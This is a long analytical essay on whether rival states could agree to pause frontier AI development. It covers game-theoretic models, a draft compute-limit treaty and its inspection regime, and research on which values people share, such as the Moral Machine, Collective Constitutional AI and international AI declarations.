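In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. Landemore and Tang think it is a mistake to describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

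Invented payoffs show the difference. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pace or race:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

If the American government thinks China will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If it thought China was equally likely to pace or race, the United States would race, even though it would prefer that both countries paced. China would reason the same way.

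If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing, however likely China is to pace. Trust no longer helps, because even a country certain that its rival would pace would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

Whether rival states could hold each other to a pause depends heavily on whether each government would rather win alone than slow down together. That depends partly on whether it expects to control the AI it builds. Suppose a joint pause is worth 4 to a country, and winning alone is worth 10 if it keeps control of its AI and nothing if it loses control. A government that puts its chance of keeping control below 40% expects less than 4 from racing alone, so it would rather pause if its rival does, as in a stag hunt. A more confident government would rather race even if its rival pauses,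 as in a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares think the builder would lose control, so they see nothing to gain by cheating. President Trump treats AI as a race to be won and seems to think a country could gain a great deal by winning alone.

The two governments may also perceive different payoffs. If China is confident and the United States is not, China will race. The United States will then race too, because its payoff is 2 if it races and 0 if it pauses alone.

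Landemore and Tang argue that countries in a stag hunt need assurance rather than coercion. Each country needs to see that the other is still cooperating, which takes verification and a witness both sides believe. Evaluators who work for the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. They also point out that the race between governments helps sustain the race between companies, since "if we slow down, China wins" is the main American argument against binding rules.

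In a prisoner's dilemma, each country also has to expect that cheating would fail. Suppose a country that races in secret gets 5 if nobody notices, but if its rival finds out in time and goes back to racing, both get 2. If the chance of discovery is *d*, cheating has an expected payoff of 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from keeping to the pause when *d* is above one-third. An agreement with monitoring that reliable could hold in either game, so negotiators would not have to settle which one they were in.

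### What a full agreement would require

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a fifteen-article agreement to show what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. Under it, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would handle the daily work. Other countries could join the agreement, and powerful ones might later join the council.

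The draft sorts training runs by their compute:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must show the technical body its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training may use at most 10^23 FLOP.

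These limits are low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but those are hard to predict before training, so they chose a compute limit with a wide margin for error. The technical body could also pause a permitted training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

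Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it had declared to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips and still use them for permitted work. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

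Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Concentrated production makes this easier, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would presumably gain access to chips that American export controls now deny it. This would give China a reason to join but would require a concession from the United States.

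The most intrusive articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The draft would therefore restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

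American and Chinese officials would monitor research by interviewing scientists, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, and think a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could watch a group that size, but they can't detect ideas through power use or satellite images. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The articles on research are therefore the hardest to enforce and the most threatening to freedom of inquiry.

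If a country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites, but the veto would block the inspection meant to resolve the suspicion.

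### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft describes how members should respond to a suspected violation, in roughly this order:

1. A country raises its concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. The Executive Council reviews the evidence. If it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.
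3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb its data centres.

A member that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not take territory or overthrow the government. The other members agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, and the council reviews the strike afterwards.

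Wording elsewhere in the draft makes the last step more dangerous. If a developer breaks the training limits without permission, members are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. They would therefore assume the same of a company that ran 10% over the limit by mistake as of a secret state programme. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate ought to prevent a strike on such a company, but each government would decide for itself, in an emergency, whether the requirement was met.

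The threat is more believable against some countries than others. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The United States and China might be willing to act together against a small country's data centre. But if either bombed the other, it would risk a nuclear war, which could be as bad as the danger the bombing was meant to prevent.

Sanctions may not stop a country from breaking a pause either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite them, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Chip sanctions could work better against most countries, because so few companies can supply the parts. They would be weaker against China, which has a growing chip industry and has already lived with American export controls for years. Between the two leading powers, the most credible punishment for cheating is for the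 other country to start racing again.

Scher and colleagues said it was hard to predict how well their proposed agreement would stop countries outside it or secret projects inside it. Leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk that someone else was secretly building superintelligence and the risk of building it themselves. There was no political will for the agreement when they wrote. They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it.

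The monitoring that Scher and colleagues describe is mainly designed to detect the training of new models. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed the arrival of superintelligence through use alone. That judgment is probably partly out of date, since a year later Amodei argued that AI's help with research had drastically accelerated progress. Inspectors would now also have to check what people were doing with existing models, and Scher and colleagues were unsure how hard that would be.

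### What inspectors can check

Large data centres are easy to find because they occupy big sites and can use as much electricity as a small city. Small clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to train a model. Scher and colleagues give these estimates, using the speed of H100 chips:

| Chips in a hidden cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | About 3 hours |
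| 10,000 | Probably easy to find | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Roughly where it becomes difficult | 117 days |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

A thousand hidden chips could thus break the limit in under two weeks, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But if a dangerous model took 10^26 operations, the same thousand chips would need more than three years to train it. The low limit is useful because it leaves a hundredfold margin between a violation and a disaster. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that margin would disappear in a little over four years, which is why the draft also restricts research.

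Inspectors at a declared site have to tell training from ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this without seeing a company's secrets. One is to account for the chips' time. For example, a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 allow at most 7.2 × 10^23 operations, too few for a banned run. Inspectors would still have to add up unexplained hours across many sites and months, because a developer could spread one run over all of them.

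Inspectors could check the operator's records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the code, and that trust would be hard for rivals to establish. Power use is less revealing, and an operator could probably disguise training as something else.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. Chips need to exchange much more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough if inspectors can visit the site.

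A more ambitious idea is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record the chip's work or limit which other chips it can communicate with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected that a version secure enough for rival states would take another two to five years. Devices that report a chip's location also need better security, since anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make it appear to be somewhere else.

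Governments might also want to confirm the results of safety tests on each other's models. A secure area inside a chip can show that the model being tested is the one the company uses, without revealing its weights. However, current chips might not withstand an attack by a determined state, and even a genuine result is of little use if the test is poor.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of development. They remain hopeful because people can often do what the technology can't yet. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras. Governments can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers' families as well. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and builders, any of whom might be frightened by what it is making. But each of these methods requires two suspicious governments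 to open some of their most sensitive buildings to each other, so an agreement based on these methods could start soon only if both sides wanted it badly.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

Even good inspections are useful only if a country has time to act on what they find. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published a model of how that time changes during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and 81% of its initial progress comes from learning. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, there is less and less to learn as the gap closes. With constant research speed, the time to catch up is

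*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that learning closes each month. In Gan's main example, which also lets research accelerate, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

Now suppose both countries pause. Their models stay the same, but they keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute for its secret project. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

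Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful cheater gets 3.2, and a country that pauses while its rival cheats gets 0.6. If monitors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country caught in time falls back to 1.0, because its rival starts racing too. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive.

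As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, monitors need to find violations faster, which makes monitoring more burdensome. On the first day of the pause, sufficient monitoring lowers each country's payoff from the agreement by about 0.86, to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 from racing. After two years, it lowers the payoff by about 1.8, to 0.7, so both countries would rather race. The payoffs from pausing and racing are equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up.

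Small changes to the assumptions move that date a long way:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
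| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, so each country gains more by cooperating. That makes each less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last the full 36 months that Gan assumes, because after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

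The dates are illustrative, and Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than estimating them from evidence. The model assumes that every finding of cheating is correct, that each country chooses only once whether to cheat, and that the leader's own cheating window is fixed at 12 months. It also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although the leader in the main example would still reach the most advanced AI first after it restarted. If only reaching that point first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating.

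Another assumption is that the honest country would start racing again if the other cheated. In Gan's scenario where an all-out race has about an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. A country that wants a pause because it fears a race may therefore be unable to make a believable threat to end the pause. After about six months of safety research the threat becomes believable, but at the original cost of monitoring the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

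Even with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% on the first day would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most either country would accept. A 68% success rate would be acceptable if both governments calculated as carefully as they do in the model, but not if one of them misjudged its chances.

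Despite these doubts, the main lesson still holds that a pause that stops training but lets countries pile up chips becomes easier to break every month. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council limit yearly AI chip production for this reason, and Gan's results make that power look more important than it does in the draft.

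### Setting limits by breakout time

Negotiators could also decide how much warning they want, then set limits that would provide it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by restricting the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The restrictions were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The method had not failed when the United States left the agreement in 2018.

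For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from permitted models and chips to a system that could, for instance, fully automate AI research or help someone release a deadly virus. Governments might aim for two or three years. If they needed a year to detect and stop a violation, an estimate of three years would leave enough time even if the actual breakout time were only a third of that.

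This approach lets negotiators trade one limit against another, for example by allowing a stronger model but fewer chips. If someone published a better training method, negotiators would have to tighten the limits, perhaps by requiring the deletion of the strongest permitted model's weights. Even today's best models might have to be deleted at the start, because a model that is harmless in itself can still leave a cheater too close to building a dangerous one, especially if it can help with the research. Copies of weights that anyone can download could not be recalled.

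Breakout time is a better target than a fixed number of operations because it is much closer to what governments care about, but it is far harder to calculate. Physicists could work out Iran's breakout time from the number and type of its centrifuges and the uranium it held. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI, and experts who disagree by years about when AI will automate research would also disagree by years about breakout time.

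Under Gan's assumptions about compute, the limits might need frequent revision. If research capacity doubles every year, a breakout time of two years at the start of a pause would fall to about 16 months after one year and to less than 10 months after two. To keep it at two years, governments would have to hold down the number of chips or keep lowering the permitted level of AI. The draft agreement lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. The limits could be based on estimates of breakout time, while inspectors measure compute.

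### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments are far from any of this. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and on the 25th the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

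*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. The leaders set no limit on training and arranged no inspections.

Xi took the risks more seriously in public than Trump did, saying in Washington that AI must develop under human control. China has accepted similar language before. In 2023 it joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither text restricts AI development, so a government could support both and still build AI as fast as it can.

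China would also have reasons to hesitate over a pause. Freezing every company at its present level would leave American companies ahead. The draft agreement would set the same low limit on new training for both countries, but American companies would keep their stronger existing models. Better access to chips might compensate China, but it would shorten the time China would need to break out of the agreement, so the United States would probably want inspectors in place before it sold any.

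The September understanding resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest on the way to a full agreement. The two countries would first set up secure communication between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and tell each other before starting very large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next request, because neither country would have to stop anything and each could begin comparing the other's declarations with what its own satellites and spies had found.

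## Which values are widely shared?

Inspectors from rival countries could agree on how many chips a building holds, but a values condition would also require their governments to agree on what the chips should be used for. Bostrom's principle and the Asilomar list both require superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but neither specifies those ideals. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the question of which ideals to choose until someone can control a superintelligence, but anyone who writes a values condition into a law or treaty needs at least a rough answer before then.

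The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, set out most of the candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because every leading Western theory either gives deeply counterintuitive answers in some cases or leaves too much open. Even a correct theory would not persuade everyone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel therefore asked whether people who continue to disagree about morality can still find a fair way to choose principles for AI.

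### Short lists and human rights

A 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues, discussed by Gabriel, compared 84 codes of AI ethics and found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, the codes differed substantially on what the principles meant, whom they bound and how to apply them. For example, two companies can both endorse fairness when one means that its hiring software must not favour men and the other means that poor people must share in the profits. Mittelstadt warned that such principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement". The largest share of the codes came from business, and Africa, Latin America and Central Asia were barely represented, so the list may mostly reflect what companies in rich countries are willing to sign.

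Human rights are more plausibly shared. Governments have written them into international law, and people support them for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others think rights have proved good at reducing suffering. Gabriel points to justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

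It is hard to decide which human rights to include. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support but give an AI little guidance about what to aim for. For example, an AI could respect everyone's negative rights while all the wealth it created went to one company. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have much less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so someone would have to work out what they require of an AI.

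### Agreement for different reasons

Human rights are Gabriel's main example of what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for different moral or religious reasons. A Catholic who believes that God gave people their dignity, a secular liberal who values autonomy and a Confucian who values social obligations might all support a rule that no AI may decide to kill a person. They don't have to agree on whose reason is right, and a treaty could include the rule without giving any of their reasons.

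People who agree for different reasons may disagree when a new case comes up. The Catholic and the liberal could disagree sharply about an AI that helps a terminally ill patient to die. Gabriel himself thought that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. He wanted the process to include all cultures and give concrete guidance, and he wanted people to still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. That last test is especially hard to apply to superintelligence, because people would have to decide whether to permit it before they could see how any principles worked in practice.

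### Fair procedures in place of agreed content

People who can't agree on principles might still agree on how to choose them. Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks people in that situation would want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would also want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this view, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

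Gabriel's later work puts even more weight on process. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and the philosopher Geoff Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that people can justify to one another. These principles should come from the right processes and can vary with context. They consider some developers' aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" too incomplete to guide a system used in many settings. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Matija Franklin suggest using impartial deliberation to identify the principles.

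People also disagree about which procedures are fair. Giving everyone one vote appeals to people who think all adults should have an equal say, but not to those who think religious authorities or scientists should decide. The veil of ignorance doesn't settle how much risk to take. A cautious person behind it might reject a superintelligence with a 5% chance of killing everyone, while a bolder one might accept that risk for a much longer life.

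Voting can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies on superintelligence:

- The first group prefers a ban to licensing, and licensing to no rules.
- The second prefers licensing to no rules, and no rules to a ban.
- The third prefers no rules to a ban, and a ban to licensing, because it expects big companies to control the licences.

If two-thirds of people prefer a ban to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to no rules, and two-thirds prefer no rules to a ban, every policy loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few mild-looking conditions in every case. Voting is still useful, since real opinions often don't form a cycle like this, but a fair procedure isn't guaranteed to reveal what humanity wants.

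### Different values for different communities

Each society could instead have AI that follows its own principles. Critics already hold algorithms to this standard when they complain that software used in American parole decisions departs from American ideas of fairness.

Gabriel gives three reasons why this approach is limited. A practice may be oppressive even if most people in a society support it. Decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict, and machines aligned with each side could make the conflict worse. And advanced AI may be a global technology that nobody can divide neatly along borders. A common compromise is to let communities adjust a model within limits that apply to everyone, though people would still have to agree on those limits. This works well for a chatbot's manners, but it is little help in deciding whether to build superintelligence, because a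 country that rejected it would still have to live with one built elsewhere.

### What people chose in the Moral Machine

Researchers have also studied which values people share. The largest such study of machine ethics is the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks them who should die. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each accident had two possible outcomes, and the website varied nine factors, including how many people would die, how old they were and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

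Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old, which means visitors chose the young roughly three times out of four. Edmond Awad said in an MIT News article, republished by the World Economic Forum (2018), that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon", but that the degree varied between countries.

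The differences followed culture. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. Visitors in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women. Only two of the nine preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters. These were a weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for saving people who crossed legally.

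The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Still, their broad agreement on saving more lives is encouraging, since the task was designed to force hard choices. A rule to save more lives could probably win support almost anywhere, but only if it didn't specify how much a child's life should count against an old man's.

Even a strong shared preference may not be a good principle. Germany's official ethics rules for self-driving cars forbid any distinction based on age, which contradicts the preference for saving the young. Visitors were also somewhat more likely to save executives than homeless people, and few would call that a shared ideal. Alignment research often overlooks this difference between preferences and principles. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 82% of the papers it reviewed treat preferences as a stand-in for values.

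### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked people directly for principles a chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

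The participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The team turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. About half its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. A model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

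This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot, but weaker evidence of values that humanity shares, because all the participants were American. The Collective Intelligence Project now gathers views from thousands of people in more than 70 countries through its Global Dialogues.

### How to count agreement

Huang and colleagues did not simply choose the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the team then multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed, so that a large group could not easily outvote a small one. The choice of method can change the result, as two invented statements and two groups of equal size show:

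| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI should never criticise religion" | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.285 |
| "AI should explain its reasons" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement has the higher average because group A likes it so much, but the second has the higher product because neither group strongly opposes it. The product seems the better guide for a rule that will bind everyone, since 70% of group B does not support the first statement.

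Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, where the cut-off was about 0.72. A statement needs the support of about 85% of each group to reach that, or of everyone in one group and 72% of the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". It does, but it requires large majorities in both groups.

A more serious problem is that the product depends on how the software sorts people. Suppose it sorted the same people by age instead, and each age group contained equal numbers from A and B. The statement about religion would then have 62.5% support in both age groups and a product of 0.39, which beats 0.36, so it would win again even though nobody had changed their mind.

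The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass the cut-off with three groups and fail with four. With twenty groups, a reasonable number for the whole world, it would need more than 98% support in each. Adjusting the formula for the number of groups would fix this, but someone would still have to decide which groups count. A treaty that required "agreement across cultures" would therefore need to specify which cultures, and a government could change the result by splitting one group or merging two.

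### Does agreement survive concrete cases?

Most people will agree that an AI should be fair. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested agreement on specific responses by asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of a series of requests. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the model mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

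This suggests that people still agree a good deal when rules are applied to real cases, though 80% may overstate how much. The model that applied the rules had already been trained on human preference data, which could have shifted its rankings towards what people like. All the participants could read English, and none reviewed the rules. The average could also hide a minority that disagreed every time, since it would still be 80% if four-fifths of participants agreed with every ranking and the other fifth with none.

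Even a popular value can mean different things to different people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and nobody opposed it. But some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness had suppressed. An AI that gave only the expert consensus on a disputed question would satisfy the first group but seem dishonest to the third.

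Many respondents also wanted an AI without bias, but disagreed about what the bias was. Some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one. The religious leader Gerrit Gong points out in *AI is not value–neutral* (2026) that someone has to decide what neutrality means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite an earlier study in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalised teaching.

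The respondents were online workers who wrote about 40 words each, so their answers show what came to mind first. Half did not mention truthfulness, but they presumably don't want an AI that lies. Nobody mentioned democracy, probably because the question was about how a model should behave, not who should govern it.

People can agree on principles and what they mean and still disagree about a case. Razeghi (2026) notes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that in a substantial share of the examples people label to train AI, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Suppose a frightened patient asks an AI about her chances of survival, which are poor. Everyone may agree that the AI should be honest and kind but disagree about how much it should tell her. Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles in the public constitution, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself.

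Shared values don't produce a shared opinion of AI as a whole, either. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. It sorted them into eleven profiles by social position and general values, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62% across the profiles, so people with similar values often disagreed about AI. In one profile, people who relied more on secular reasoning were more favourable to AI, while in another they appeared to be less so. Even if negotiators found a list of values that everyone accepted, people could therefore still disagree about whether building superintelligence would serve those values.

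### The same words in different international texts

Governments find it easy to endorse shared values in general terms. At India's AI summit in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that invoked "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Three other texts are specific enough to compare:

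| Text | Values | Support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, peaceful and just societies | UNESCO's member states, including China | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Binds states that ratify it |
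| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy, freedom | A Chinese government proposal | None |

Xi Jinping called the six Chinese values the "common values of humanity" at the United Nations in 2015. Democracy is on that list and in the title of the Council of Europe's convention, but the word means something different in each. The convention connects democracy with the separation of powers, independent courts and people's ability to take part in public debate. The Chinese government calls its one-party system a "whole-process people's democracy" and says countries should not impose their own understanding of values on others. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot that helped citizens organise an opposition party might support democracy as the convention describes it and break the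 law in China.

Human rights are just as open to interpretation. UNESCO's recommendation says governments should not use AI for mass surveillance. China accepted the text, although its police use one of the world's largest networks of cameras. Chinese officials also treat subsistence and development as the most basic human rights, while Western governments usually put more weight on civil liberties.

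Western governments also exempt some of their own activities. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Defence and national security are two of the most likely uses of a superintelligence. The convention does require each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This requirement comes closer than anything else in the three texts to a conditional pause based on values. But each state judges for itself, and the requirement concerns particular uses of AI, not the development of more capable models.

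Reporters can blur these differences further. In October 2026 the British computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that he hoped societies could agree on what "common, shared ethical values" would look like. Shao's report (2026) was headlined *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*. "Common values of humanity" is Beijing's phrase for a list the government has already drawn up, whereas Shadbolt was describing an agreement that people might reach.

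States that accept the same values may also rank them differently. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, the American delegate stressed economic growth and liberty, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom. A government that cares most about development could endorse every principle behind a pause and still see the pause as a way for rich countries to keep the best AI for themselves.

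### Is it easier to agree on what to prevent?

Prohibitions have a practical advantage over goals, because an AI can usually obey a hundred prohibitions at once by doing nothing, whereas pursuing several goals means dividing money, chips and attention among them. This fits Gabriel's observation that negative rights have wider support than positive ones. It also fits one of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's clearest findings. Of the 282 people who mentioned AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, 265 were against it.

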